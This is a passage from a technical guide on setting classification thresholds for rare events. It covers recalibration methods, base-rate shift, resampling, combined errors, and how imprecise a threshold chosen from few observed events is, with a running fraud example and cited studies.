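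Cases with the same score can have different true probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the variance of these probabilities the *grouping loss*. Neither changing the threshold on the score nor ordinary recalibration can remove it. The running example has no grouping loss because the signal is the only information about each case.

The variance doesn't fully determine how much money the operator loses, because this also depends on how many of the true probabilities are on the wrong side of t\*. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore derive limits. For cases with event frequency c and variance V, the loss per case is at most

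½(L + B) × (√(V + (c − t\*)²) − |c − t\*|).

In the example with two kinds of customer, V is 0.0004. The true loss is 2.5 units, between a lower limit of zero and an upper limit of 3.1.

Grouping loss harms decisions most when c is close to t\*. If cases that score 30% are a mixture of 25% and 35% risks, the operator should still flag them all. If cases that score 2% are an even mixture of 0% and 4% risks, flagging and not flagging have the same expected cost, but telling the two groups apart would gain an average of 5 units per case. The formulas only place this loss between 0.2 and 5 units, so they are not very informative for rare events.

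One remedy is to recalibrate separately within groups of similar cases, which is equivalent to giving each group its own threshold on the original score. In the example, the new customers' scores would rise to 5% and the established customers' scores would fall to 1%. But each group contains fewer events from which to estimate the correction.

#### The hate-speech experiments

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested whether these formulas predict how much a model's decisions will improve. They used six language models that detect hate speech, 14 datasets, and 11 values of t\* between 0.01 and 0.99. They tried nine ways of improving each model's probabilities after training: five recalibration methods, recalibration within groups, retraining the last layer, and two methods that train a new tree-based model on the original model's inputs and output.

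The estimated loss from miscalibration explained 88% of the variation in how much isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, improved the payoff. Expected calibration error and three similar measures predicted the improvement very poorly, as the formula implies they should, since they ignore t\*.

The further improvement from the more elaborate methods was harder to predict. The estimated loss from grouping explained about half of the variation in this improvement, while the Brier score, the AUC and the standard calibration measures each explained at most 10%. The sum of the two estimated losses explained 83% of the variation in the total gain from retraining the last layer.

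Isotonic regression improved payoffs more than the other four ordinary recalibration methods and was at least ten times faster. Retraining the last layer and training new tree-based models improved payoffs further, but one of the tree-based methods took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. Perez-Lebel and colleagues conclude that developing better recalibration methods has diminishing returns and that reducing grouping loss is more promising.

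The results cover thresholds from very low to very high, so they don't show how well the estimates work for rare events specifically. The binning would also need to change. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated the calibration curve by sorting cases into 15 bins of equal size. In the running example, the top bin would contain the 6,667 highest-scoring cases, and the best threshold, which flags about 3,870, would be in the middle of that bin.

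### Which recalibration method to use when events are few

The three most common recalibration methods make different assumptions about the calibration curve.

- **Platt scaling** assumes a particular shape. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) applies it to log-odds: the new log-odds are A times the old log-odds plus B, and the analyst estimates A and B from cases with known outcomes. If reported odds are three times too high, the right values are A = 1 and B = −1.10.
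- **Isotonic regression** assumes only that the event frequency never falls as the score rises. It fits a rising series of steps.
- **Binning** sorts cases into groups by score and gives every case in a group the group's event frequency.

Suppose the operator in the running example sets aside 10,000 cases for recalibration. About 50 are events, but only about nine of those have true probabilities between 1% and 4%. Isotonic regression and binning rely mostly on those nine events to estimate the curve near 2%. Platt scaling uses all 50, which makes it much steadier if its assumption about the curve's shape is right. If it isn't, the estimate at 2% may be wrong, because about two-thirds of the events score above 4% and strongly influence the fit. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which Platt scaling may need less data but can be biased, while isotonic regression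 tends to overfit small samples.

Binning also has a problem that more data doesn't fix. With the 15 equal-sized bins, about 6% of the cases in the top bin are events, so the operator flags the whole bin, which is the same as using a threshold of 1% and loses about 8,000 a month. With ten bins of equal *width*, only 0.25% of the cases in the first bin are events, so the operator flags nothing that scores below 10% and loses 33,000 a month. An operator who uses bins should make them narrow around t\*.

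#### What recent comparisons found

Manokhin and Grønhaug tested five recalibration methods on their 21 models, using separate cases for training, recalibration and testing. Beta calibration and Venn–Abers prediction, two less familiar methods, did best. Beta calibration adds a third parameter to Platt's formula so that it can adjust low and high scores differently. Venn–Abers prediction fits isotonic regression twice for each new case, once treating the case as an event and once as a non-event, and combines the two results.

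Venn–Abers reduced log loss by 14.2% on average, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%. But Platt scaling improved log loss in only 49.8% of the tests, compared with 67.1% for beta calibration and 63.2% for Venn–Abers. Isotonic regression made log loss slightly worse on average. Some of the strongest models, including CatBoost (a boosted-tree model), seldom benefited from any method. This may be partly because setting aside cases for recalibration leaves fewer for training.

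The poor result for isotonic regression seems to conflict with the hate-speech experiments, where it was the best recalibration method. The choice of measures probably explains some of the difference. Isotonic regression can give a range of cases a score of exactly 0, and log loss penalizes this extremely heavily if one of them turns out to be an event. For an operator with a threshold of 2%, a missed event does the same harm whether its score was 0 or 1.9%. Isotonic regression also reduced the Brier score by 3.7% on average in Manokhin and Grønhaug's tests, nearly as much as the two best methods.

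*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) is closer to the rare-event problem, with 15 datasets in which events made up 0.17% to 30% of cases. It assumes that a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm. Its system decides clear cases automatically and sends ambiguous ones to a person. The table gives the average cost per case, where a false alarm costs 1.

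| Type of model | No recalibration | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.109 |
| Random forests and similar | 0.156 | 0.154 | 0.118 |
| Logistic regression | 0.182 | 0.178 | 0.351 |

Isotonic regression looks clearly better for the tree-based models, but these figures appear to leave out the cost of human reviews. Another method in the same paper sends 72% of cases to a person and has a reported cost of only 0.021 per case, which would be impossible if reviews cost more than about 0.03 each. With boosted trees, isotonic regression increased the share of cases sent for review from 34% to 46%. Its advantage would therefore disappear if a review cost more than about 0.35. (The paper's text reports that isotonic regression reduced the number of reviews for random forests, but its table has the opposite result.)

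The number of events is a better guide than the number of cases to whether a sample is large enough for isotonic regression. Singh and colleagues treat 200 cases as enough, but at a base rate of 0.5%, 200 cases contain one event on average.

None of these comparisons measures the payoff at a low threshold after recalibrating with a few dozen events, which is what a rare-event operator most needs to know. Until one does, Platt scaling or beta calibration on the log-odds is a sensible starting point with few events, and isotonic regression is worth trying once there are hundreds near the threshold. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports that recalibration can also repair most of the damage from resampling the training data. If the predicted and observed numbers of events near t\* already agree, the evidence from strong models suggests leaving the scores alone.

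### Setting a threshold when the error is unknown

An operator may suspect that scores are miscalibrated but have no outcomes with which to correct them, for example when a hospital starts using a model developed elsewhere. Rothblum and Yona assume that the operator knows only a limit, α, on how far any score can be from the true frequency. They look for the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret over all models and populations within this limit.

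For t\* below one-half, their answer is:

- if α is at most t\*, keep the threshold at t\*
- if α is between t\* and 2t\*, lower the threshold to 2t\* − α
- if α is 2t\* or more, flag everyone

The rule is the mirror image for t\* above one-half, where a large α raises the threshold.

The running example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose α is 0.03 and the operator keeps the threshold at 2%. A case that scores just under 2% could have a true probability of up to 5%, so leaving it alone could lose up to 500 × 0.03, or 15 units. A case that scores just over 2% could have a true probability as low as 0, so flagging it could lose at most 10 units. Lowering the threshold reduces the first loss, and at a threshold of 1% both are 10 units.

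Rothblum and Yona prove that the worst case always occurs when every case has the same score, so comparing these two losses is enough.

#### The brain-injury experiment

Rothblum and Yona tested the idea on data from 2,159 brain-injury patients in two trials, 23% of whom died within six months. They fitted a logistic regression to 80% of the patients and tested it on the rest. They also derived a second rule, which limits the average calibration error instead of the maximum.

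Rothblum and Yona first gave each rule the model's actual error on the test patients and repeated the comparison for 100 random splits of the data. The rule based on average error gave a small improvement over using t\*. The rule based on maximum error often made decisions worse, and they conclude that it may be too cautious. Few patients had a high predicted risk, so the calibration error there was large. Because of that error, the rule also changed the threshold for low-risk decisions, where the model had been working well.

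They used the average-error rule for the remaining tests. It helped when the model had learned from few patients, but when the model had more training data, it did more harm than good to assume a large error. The rule also helped patients who had lacked oxygen before or at admission, for whom the model was much less well calibrated. At some thresholds, using the model on these patients with the ordinary t\* was worse than not using it. Assuming an average error of 0.2 removed nearly all of that harm. A later version of the paper, by Rothblum and Yona (2023), focuses on subgroups like this one.

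#### Trying the rules on a rare event

The problems are much more serious when events are rare than in the brain-injury data, where deaths were common. The table applies the maximum-error rule to the running example and also gives the payoff if the scores are in fact calibrated.

| Largest possible error (α) | Recommended threshold | Monthly payoff if the scores are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 or less | 2% | 150,000 |
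| 0.025 | 1.5% | 148,600 |
| 0.03 | 1% | 141,600 |
| 0.04 or more | Flag everyone | −750,000 |

Allowing for an error of even four percentage points means investigating all 100,000 cases, because a case with a score of 0.02% might really have a 4% chance of being an event. If most cases had that chance, there would be thousands of events a month instead of 500, so even a rough idea of the base rate is enough to rule out an error that large in most scores. Rothblum and Yona designed the rule for someone who knows nothing about the population, and suggest that further work could use the distribution of scores.

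The average-error rule has the opposite problem because it keeps the threshold at t\* until the average error exceeds t\*. The classifier with tripled odds has an average error of only 0.0064, so the rule leaves the threshold at 2% and the operator still loses 14%. If the assumed error rose just above 0.02, the recommended threshold would drop sharply, to almost zero at 0.0204.

For rare events, it makes more sense to limit the error as a factor in the odds. Suppose the operator believes that the reported odds are wrong by the same factor for every case, and are at most three times too high or too low. The operator could then lose up to 21,500 a month by keeping the threshold at 2%. Raising it to about 2.2% reduces the largest possible loss to about 18,000, and no other threshold does better. The best threshold barely moves because the possible errors in the two directions nearly balance,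 so finding out which way the scores are wrong would help far more than adjusting the threshold.

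## How should the threshold change when the base rate differs from the training data?

A change in the base rate can make all the reported odds wrong by the same factor. This error is like the calibration errors just described, except that an operator who knows the base rates in the training data and in use can calculate the factor.

### The correction for a new base rate

Suppose events become more or less common, but events and non-events each keep looking the same. This is called prior shift, or label shift. Each signal then keeps its likelihood ratio, and only the prior odds change, so

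new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)],

where π is the base rate in the training data and π′ is the new one.

If the base rate in the running example doubles to 1%, the prior odds go from 1:199 to 1:99, and every case's odds rise by a factor of 2.01. A case with an old score of 2% now has a true probability of 3.9%. The operator can correct every score and keep the threshold at 2%, or leave the scores alone and divide the threshold's odds by 2.01, which takes them from 1:49 to about 1:98 and lowers the threshold to 1.0%. Elkan proves an equivalent formula and points out that it lets a model trained on one population be used on another.

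| New base rate | Correct cut on the old score | Payoff at the correct cut | Payoff if the cut stays at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 17% | 6,900 | −16,600 |
| 0.25% | 3.9% | 62,500 | 57,400 |
| 0.5% (unchanged) | 2.0% | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| 1% | 1.0% | 346,000 | 335,000 |
| 5% | 0.19% | 2,141,000 | 1,816,000 |

If the base rate doubles, keeping the old threshold loses only 3% of the payoff, and if it halves, 8%. But if events become ten times rarer, keeping the old threshold is worse than never flagging anything, because the classifier still raises about 3,500 false alarms a month and now catches only 38 events, too few to offset them.

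### When the scores need no correction

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two reasons for a change in the base rate. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms. If the disease spreads, people who have it have the same symptoms as before, so correcting the scores for the new base rate is appropriate. In prognosis, a patient's characteristics influence a later outcome. If a hospital starts admitting older patients, more of them die, but a patient of a given age may have the same risk as before. In that case the scores are still right, and correcting them would count the increase twice.

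An operator who knows the new base rate can tell these situations apart by averaging the model's uncorrected scores on new cases. In the running example, prior shift from 0.5% to 1% raises the average only to 0.62%, because each score still assumes the old base rate. If the base rate rose only because there are more high-risk cases, the average rises to 1%. An average between the two suggests a mixture, in which case recalibrating on recent outcomes is safer than using the formula.

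### Resampling and class weights

Developers often change the base rate deliberately. They delete non-events from the training data or duplicate events until the two classes are equally common, or they give events more weight during training. *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?* describes the effect of deleting non-events as a "warping" of the predicted probabilities.

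Training on a 50/50 mix changes the prior odds in the running example from 1:199 to 1:1, which multiplies every case's odds by 199. A case with a true probability of 2% then has odds of 199:49, or a score of 0.80. The 2% threshold therefore becomes 0.80 on the new score.

| Cut on the balanced score | True probability at the cut | Events caught | False alarms | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2% | 377 | 3,490 | 150,000 |
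| 0.50 | 0.5% | 447 | 10,500 | 114,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.01% | 499 | 61,700 | −373,000 |

The last row shows the result when one person balances the training data and another applies the 2% threshold. Either step alone would address the problem that the default threshold misses most rare events. Together they correct for rarity twice, which turns a gain of 150,000 a month into a loss of 373,000.

The middle row is a more common choice. Balancing the classes and keeping the default threshold gives the same cutoff as maximizing Youden's index.

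Elkan also gives the mix that makes a fixed threshold correct. If the software uses a threshold t₀ and the right one is t\*, the developer should multiply the number of non-events by

[t\*/(1 − t\*)] × [(1 − t₀)/t₀].

With t₀ = 0.5 and t\* = 0.02, the fraction of non-events to keep is 1/49. The developer keeps all 500 events and about 2,030 of the 99,500 non-events, so events make up about 20% of the training cases rather than 50%. This multiplies every case's odds of being an event by 49, so a case at the break-even odds of 1 to 49 moves to even odds. A developer who uses class weights instead can get the same effect by giving each event 49 times the weight of a non-event. Weighting the classes inversely to their frequency would make that ratio 199.

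These formulas are exact only if resampling leaves the distribution of features within each class unchanged. Random deletion, random duplication and class weights meet this condition, but SMOTE, which creates artificial events by interpolating between real ones, does not. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) argues that the resulting distortion disappears only as the number of real events grows, which means it can persist when a developer has few of them.

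### Does rebalancing produce a better model?

A developer can undo the effect of rebalancing on the threshold, so rebalancing is worthwhile only if it helps the model rank cases better. Elkan expects little improvement. A naive Bayes model learns what each class looks like separately, so changing the class mix changes only its estimate of the base rate. For decision trees, Elkan proves that a splitting rule based on √(p(1 − p)) produces the same splits whatever the mix, and argues that other common rules behave similarly. The exception is pruning, which removes branches to simplify a tree. When events are rare, standard pruning can leave a tree that always predicts "non-event".

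Alsulaimawi compared several methods on datasets where the base rate was the same in training and testing. The table gives F1 scores, for which higher is better.

| Dataset | No adjustment | SMOTE | Threshold moved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast proteins | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Abalone | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Thyroid illness | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Mammography | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

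SMOTE looks very effective compared with an unadjusted model, but moving the threshold achieves almost the same improvement without artificial data. A method that combines undersampling with boosting did three or four points better than moving the threshold, but it also combines many models, so the gain may not come from undersampling.

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found that weighting errors during training can do harm. They trained neural networks on chest X-rays and everyday photographs, counting errors on one class 99 times as heavily as errors on the others. They compared this with ordinary training followed by a correction that multiplies the favoured class's probability by 99 and rescales. They repeated each training run five times. Both approaches have the same weighted objective.

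Correcting afterwards gave a lower average weighted loss in all seven comparisons, by between 1.4% and 27%. For pneumonia, which was present in 0.3% of the training X-rays, the reduction was 7%. The paper's measure of the quality of the final decisions improved less, rising by 5.8% for pneumonia and 2.3% for a collapsed lung, and did not change for two other conditions. These results use the point in each training run that scored best on the test data, which makes both methods look better than they are.

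Autor and colleagues explain the result by how weighting changes what the model gains from learning. With a 99-to-1 weighting, the ideal output is 92% for a true probability of 10% and 99.9% for a true probability of 90%, so learning to tell such cases apart reduces the training loss very little. But they also note that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, and when events are rare, nearly all true probabilities are extreme. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against weighting rare events than this explanation is.

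A more obvious drawback of undersampling is that it discards data. In the running example, the sampling variance of the estimated gap between the two average signals is proportional to 1/500 + 1/n, where n is the number of non-events kept. Cutting n from 99,500 to 500 doubles the variance, but keeping 5,000 raises it by only 9%. A developer who needs a smaller dataset can keep ten non-events per event and correct the scores afterwards. Otherwise, it is better to start with ordinary training and then apply the right threshold.

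### Estimating the new base rate from scores

An operator who doesn't know the new base rate may still have plenty of new scores without outcomes. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate the base rate from these scores with the expectation-maximization algorithm:

1. Start by guessing that the base rate hasn't changed.
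2. Correct every score for the guessed base rate.
3. Average the corrected scores, and use the average as the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

If the true base rate in the running example is now 1%, the first pass gives 0.62%. Each later pass closes at least a quarter of the remaining gap. In the experiments by Saerens and colleagues, this method estimated base rates better than a standard alternative, and correcting the scores always improved accuracy when the base rate had changed.

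A simpler method uses the number of flags. If the classifier catches a share c of events and flags a share f of non-events, then

π′ = (share of all cases flagged − f) / (c − f).

In the running example, doubling the base rate raises the number of flags at the 2% cut from 3,870 to 4,230 a month. Chance would typically change the total by only about 60, so the increase is easy to detect. But the same increase would occur with no extra events if the false-alarm rate rose from 3.5% to 3.9%. Non-events so outnumber events that a slight change in their features can add as many flags as doubling the base rate.

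Counting only cases that score above 50% is safer. That count rises from 134 to 230 when the base rate doubles, and the false-alarm rate at that threshold would have to more than triple to cause the same increase.

An operator who investigates every flag can get an even better estimate of the number of events by dividing the number of confirmed events by the share of events that the classifier catches. If 755 flags a month turn out to be events and the classifier catches 75.5% of events, there are about 1,000 events a month. This estimate doesn't depend on non-events.

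#### When the events themselves change

All these estimates assume that events still look the same, but fraudsters have an incentive to change how their frauds look. Suppose the number of frauds doubles to 1,000 a month, but fraudsters learn to make them look more ordinary, so their average signal falls from 2.5 to 1.5. At the 2% cut, the operator catches 378 frauds, compared with 377 before, and the number of false alarms barely changes. The operator would infer from either count that the base rate is still 0.5%, even though the number of missed frauds has risen from 123 to 622.

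The best threshold on the old score would now be about 0.46%, and leaving it at 2% loses 38,000 a month, a fifth of the achievable payoff. Correcting for the base rate alone would not give that threshold, because the old score no longer has the right relationship to the odds.

The operator can detect this problem by estimating the base rate at two cuts. At the 50% cut, confirmed frauds fall from 96 to 31, which implies about 160 frauds a month, while the 2% cut implies 500. Under prior shift, the two estimates would agree. To find out how many frauds there are, the operator has to investigate a random sample of unflagged cases.

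#### Updating the threshold after every case

Alsulaimawi proposes adjusting the threshold continuously, keeping the estimated likelihood ratios fixed and updating the base rate from two signals. One is the corrected score of the latest case, with a suggested weight of 60% in the experiments. The other is the share of the last 100 cases that look more like events than non-events, as indicated by a likelihood ratio above 1.

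In tests where events became four times rarer than in training, the method had an F1 score of 0.48 on the yeast data and 0.68 on the mammography data. The best competing method scored 0.42 and 0.61, and SMOTE scored 0.31 and 0.49. In another test, the base rate jumped from 3% to 12%, and the estimate caught up after 30 to 50 cases.

These tests created the shifts by resampling, which keeps the distribution of features among events the same. When Alsulaimawi added enough noise to the features, performance collapsed. The method also did worse than SMOTE when the scores were badly miscalibrated. The recommended safeguard is an average calibration error below 0.05, but even a useless model can achieve that when events are rare.

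The second signal, the share of cases with a likelihood ratio above 1, can also overestimate the base rate, although the convergence proof treats it as nearly unbiased. In the running example, the share is 11% when the true base rate is 0.5%, because 10.6% of non-events have a ratio above 1. With its weight of 40%, this signal alone adds 4.4 percentage points to the estimate. If the estimate settled at 4.4%, the payoff would fall from 150,000 to about 54,000. The method presumably did better in the published tests because fewer non-events there resembled events. An operator with rare events should replace this signal with the count of confirmed catches.

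### One model for several base rates

A developer may want to choose a model for many hospitals with different disease rates. Flores and colleagues propose fixing the payoff ratio, correcting the scores for each base rate, and averaging the net benefit over a range of base rates. They spread the weight evenly over the log-odds of the base rate, so with a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half the weight goes to base rates below 1 in 1,000.

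Public data on deaths in intensive care illustrate the value of separating the base rate from the model's performance. The difference in accuracy between African American and Caucasian patients came entirely from their different death rates. At equal death rates, the model was consistently less accurate for African American patients, although the sample was too small for general conclusions.

The average assumes that each hospital knows its own base rate when it uses the model, which Flores and colleagues list as a limitation. A hospital that doesn't know its base rate should set the threshold using the mean of the plausible values, because the expected payoff for any fixed cut is linear in the base rate, just as it is in B and L. If the base rate is spread evenly in log-odds between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, its mean is about 0.21%, twice the middle value of 0.1%. Using the middle value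 would therefore set the threshold too high.

### Does a miss cost more when events are rarer?

So far the payoffs have stayed the same while the base rate changed. Nikolopoulos (2025) argues in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* that in fields such as bank supervision and reliability engineering, the cost of a miss grows roughly in proportion to 1/π as events become rarer. If so, the higher cost offsets the lower base rate, and the best cut on the uncorrected score stays the same. In the running example, if the base rate fell to 0.05%, B would rise from 490 to 4,900 and the best cut would still be 2%.

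This assumption oddly implies that a bank that prevented nine-tenths of its card fraud would be no better off, because each remaining fraud would do ten times the damage. The total at stake would be 245,000 a month whether there were 500 events worth 490 each or 50 worth 4,900 each.

The argument is more plausible as a comparison between *kinds* of event. Bank failures are rarer than late loan payments, and each one does far more harm. But an operator can give each kind its own B, and it doesn't follow that B rises when one kind becomes less common. Nikolopoulos gives reasons why it might in particular fields, such as the attention regulators pay to unexpected defaults, but doesn't estimate how fast the cost rises.

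With fixed payoffs and scores corrected for the new base rate, the best threshold stays at t\* as events become rarer. Nikolopoulos also objects that the threshold that maximizes many measures moves towards 0 or 1 as the base rate falls. In one simulation, the threshold that maximizes F1 rose from about 0.55 to 0.99 as the base rate fell from 1% to one in a million. This is a fair criticism of F1, because its implied payoffs depend on the base rate. But the simulation keeps the distribution of scores within each class fixed, so the scores are not corrected for the falling base rate.

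The proposed alternative is to maximize

(share of events caught) / [α × (share of non-events flagged) + 1 − α],

where α is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. With the running example's payoff ratio of 49, α is 0.02. The resulting cut flags 62% of non-events and loses about 375,000 a month, almost exactly as much as applying the 2% threshold to a balanced score. The cause is similar, since the formula compares shares within each class and leaves out how much larger one class is.

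The paper's credit application has the same problem. Nikolopoulos obtains a threshold of about 1% on predicted default probabilities when a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. If those probabilities are calibrated, as the paper states, the threshold should be 1/21, or 4.8%. A threshold of 1% is right for a lender for whom a missed default costs 99 times as much as a false alarm.

### How errors combine

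An operator can get the payoff ratio, the base rate and the calibration wrong all at once. The best cut on the likelihood ratio is the ROC slope given earlier, (L/B) × (1 − π)/π. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and a calibration error that multiplies all odds by the same factor adds one more term. The total error in log-odds is therefore

ln(assumed B/L ÷ true B/L) + ln(prior odds in the scores ÷ true prior odds) + calibration error.

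A positive total means the operator flags too many cases. Here are some combinations for the running example, where the true payoff ratio is 49 and the true base rate is 0.5%.

| Assumed payoff ratio | Base rate in the training data | Remaining calibration error | Total | Share of payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true ratio (−0.69) | 1% (+0.70) | None | About 0 | About 0 |
| Twice the true ratio (+0.69) | 1% (+0.70) | Odds a third of the true odds (−1.10) | +0.29 | 1% |
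| Twice the true ratio (+0.69) | 1% (+0.70) | None | +1.39 | 24% |
| Half the true ratio (−0.69) | 0.25% (−0.70) | Odds a third of the true odds (−1.10) | −2.49 | 40% |
| Twice the true ratio (+0.69) | 1% (+0.70) | Odds three times too high (+1.10) | +2.49 | 82% |

The three errors in the last row would separately cause losses of about 5%, 5% and 14%. Together they cause a loss of 82%, because the loss grows faster than the total error. If three errors are independent and each is typically a factor of two, they partly cancel on average, so the typical combined error is a factor of about 3.3.

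When errors cancel, correcting only one of them can also make results worse. In the first row, correcting the scores for the base rate without changing the payoff ratio would reduce the payoff by 4.4%. An operator who sees results worsen after a correct adjustment should check the other two terms before reversing it.

The base-rate and calibration errors don't need to be separated, because their combined effect can be measured from outcomes. If 4% of cases scored near 2% turn out to be events, the odds implied by those scores are too low by a factor of about two, whatever the cause. An error in the payoff ratio can't be measured this way, because outcomes show how often events happen but not the value of catching one.

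## How precisely can a threshold be set from few observed events?

An operator can compute t\* from the payoffs and apply it to calibrated scores, or try many thresholds on past cases with known outcomes (validation data) and keep the one with the highest payoff. The second method also needs L and B, so it doesn't avoid the uncertainty about payoffs. It works with miscalibrated scores because it doesn't require scores to be probabilities, but its result depends on the few events that happen to score near the threshold.

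### Searching for the best threshold

scikit-learn's *TunedThresholdClassifierCV* automates the search. The full procedure has six steps:

1. The developer sets aside a test set and doesn't touch it until the last step.
2. The tool splits the remaining cases into five parts, each with about the same share of events.
3. It trains the model on four parts and scores the fifth, then repeats this until every part has scores from a model that didn't train on it. This is called cross-validation.
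4. It averages each candidate threshold's payoff over the five parts and selects the threshold with the highest average.
5. It retrains the model on all five parts and attaches the selected threshold.
6. The developer measures the payoff on the test set, once.

Two of the tool's default settings work poorly for rare events. First, unless the developer supplies a payoff formula, the tool maximizes balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of events caught and the share of non-events not flagged. This selects the same threshold as Youden's index, and that threshold loses 24% of the payoff in the running example. Second, the tool tries only 100 evenly spaced thresholds, which are about one percentage point apart if the scores run from 0 to 1. This is too coarse for a developer who expects a threshold near 2%, but the developer can supply a finer list.

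Scikit-learn demonstrates the tool on the German loan data, where 300 of 1,000 applicants are bad risks and lending to one costs five times as much as refusing a good customer. The search selected a threshold of 0.02, which reduced the cost on the 250 test applicants from 232 at the default threshold to 134. Refusing everyone would have cost 175, less than using the model at its default threshold.

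With calibrated scores, the right threshold would have been one in six. The search chose a much lower one, presumably because the model gave some bad risks scores close to zero. When the same demonstration skipped cross-validation and searched on the cases that had trained the model, it selected 0.28, and a wide range of thresholds appeared to produce almost no error costs. The model had nearly memorized those cases, so its scores separated them far better than they would separate new ones.

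According to the scikit-learn documentation, searching for a threshold is unnecessary if the scores are calibrated and the data are representative. In Ferri and colleagues' comparison on 26 datasets, neither approach was consistently better.

### Why the winning threshold looks too good

A threshold's payoff on validation data is partly luck. Choosing the threshold with the highest total payoff favours thresholds that were lucky on those particular cases, and that luck doesn't carry over to new cases.

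A fraud study by Biao (2025), in *SecureBank*, shows how large the difference can be. Biao used the same European card payment data as scikit-learn and assumed that a missed fraud costs 50 times as much as a false alarm. Biao tried every distinct score in the validation data as a threshold, then applied the selected threshold once to the test data.

| | Frauds | Misses | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
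| Validation data | 98 | 13 | 34 | 684 |
| Test data | 99 | 23 | 31 | 1,181 |

The cost was 73% higher on the test data, almost entirely because of ten more misses. Some of that increase is due to chance. If the classifier misses each fraud with probability 13/98, the number of misses varies by about 3.4 from one sample of 98 frauds to the next, which changes the cost by about 168. A gap of ten misses is nearly twice what chance typically produces between two such samples, so the search probably also contributed by selecting a threshold that happened to do well on the data it used. A single split can't separate the two causes, and Biao recommends repeating the experiment with other splits.

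The search was still useful because it exposed a probable calibration problem that an operator who corrected only for the class weights would have missed. With these costs, t\* is 1/51, or about 2%. Biao trained the model with balanced class weights, which multiply the odds by about 578, so the equivalent threshold on the weighted score is 0.92. The search selected 0.9991, which would correspond to a true probability of 67% if the weights were the only distortion. Bad miscalibration from some other source is a more likely explanation for such a large gap than luck.

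Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured the overstatement better in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They pooled 100 studies of the questionnaire and treated the 44,503 participants, 10% of whom had major depression, as a complete population. They then drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes and selected the cut-off that maximized Youden's index in each sample.

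| Participants | People with depression (approximate) | Average overstatement of the share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6.4 points |
| 200 | 20 | 4.9 points |
| 500 | 50 | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.8 points |

The small samples are realistic. A review cited by Levis and colleagues found that such studies had a median of 194 participants and about 20 cases of depression. About three-quarters of the studies found a cut-off different from the standard one, and 40% of those recommended the new one.

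### The number of events limits precision

Suppose the operator in the running example has 10,000 validation cases, 50 of them events, and wants to choose between thresholds of 1% and 2%. The two thresholds treat a case differently only if it scores between them. On average, four events and 279 non-events fall in that range, so lowering the threshold from 2% to 1% gains 1,960 and loses 2,790. But the 1% threshold will look better if the sample contains six or more events in that range, which happens about one time in five. With 500 events in the validation data, the 1% threshold looks better less than 1% of the time.

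Extra non-events barely improve the precision of the threshold. At the break-even probability, pB equals (1 − p)L. Events add pB² to the random variation in the payoff and non-events add (1 − p)L², so the events' share is B/L times as large. That ratio is 49 here, which means events cause 98% of the random variation near the threshold, and a developer with only 50 events is limited by that number even with ten million non-events.

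The table shows the estimated effect of the number of events in the running example. The estimates use a large-sample approximation, so the figures for 50 events are rough.

| Events in the validation data | Range of about two-thirds of searched thresholds | Average monthly loss from using them | Average overstatement of the monthly payoff | Typical chance error in the payoff at any fixed threshold |
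|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3% to 3.1% | 3,000 | 12,000 | 30,000 |
| 500 | 1.6% to 2.4% | 700 | 2,600 | 9,500 |
| 5,000 | 1.8% to 2.2% | 100 | 600 | 3,000 |

With 50 events, the operator can't tell whether the classifier earns 120,000 or 180,000 a month, but the threshold found by the search loses only about 2% on average. Earnings change little near the best threshold, so it is hard to find, but a slightly wrong threshold loses little money.

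The flatness also means that extra data narrows the range more slowly. The chance error in a payoff falls with the square root of the number of events, so halving it takes four times as many events. The spread of the searched threshold falls only with the cube root, so halving it takes eight times as many.

Simulations in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) fit this pattern once samples are large. At a base rate of 2.5%, they searched for the threshold that maximizes the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between flags and outcomes. The threshold's standard deviation was 51% of its average with about 12 events, 42% with 50, 32% with 200, 21% with 800 and 13% with 3,200. The last fourfold increase in events reduced the spread by a factor of 1.6, the cube root of four. The highest coefficient found also fell from 0.525 with 12 events to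 0.418 with 3,200, so the smallest samples overstated it by about a quarter.

#### Recalibrating usually needs fewer events than searching

The search and isotonic regression both rely on the events near the threshold, whereas Platt scaling uses all the events. Suppose the reported odds are wrong by the same unknown factor for every case. If the operator estimates that factor from the 50 validation events and then applies t\*, about two-thirds of the resulting thresholds are equivalent to between 1.7% and 2.3% on a correct score, and the average loss is about 400 a month instead of 3,000.

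The assumption of a constant factor can fail, as it apparently did in Biao's data. With few events, a reasonable compromise is to recalibrate, compute the threshold, and use the search as a check. If the search selects a threshold whose odds are within a factor of two of the computed one's, 50 events are too few to show that the computed one is wrong. If the two are far apart, the operator should look at the calibration curve near the threshold before trusting either.

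### Estimating the error with the bootstrap

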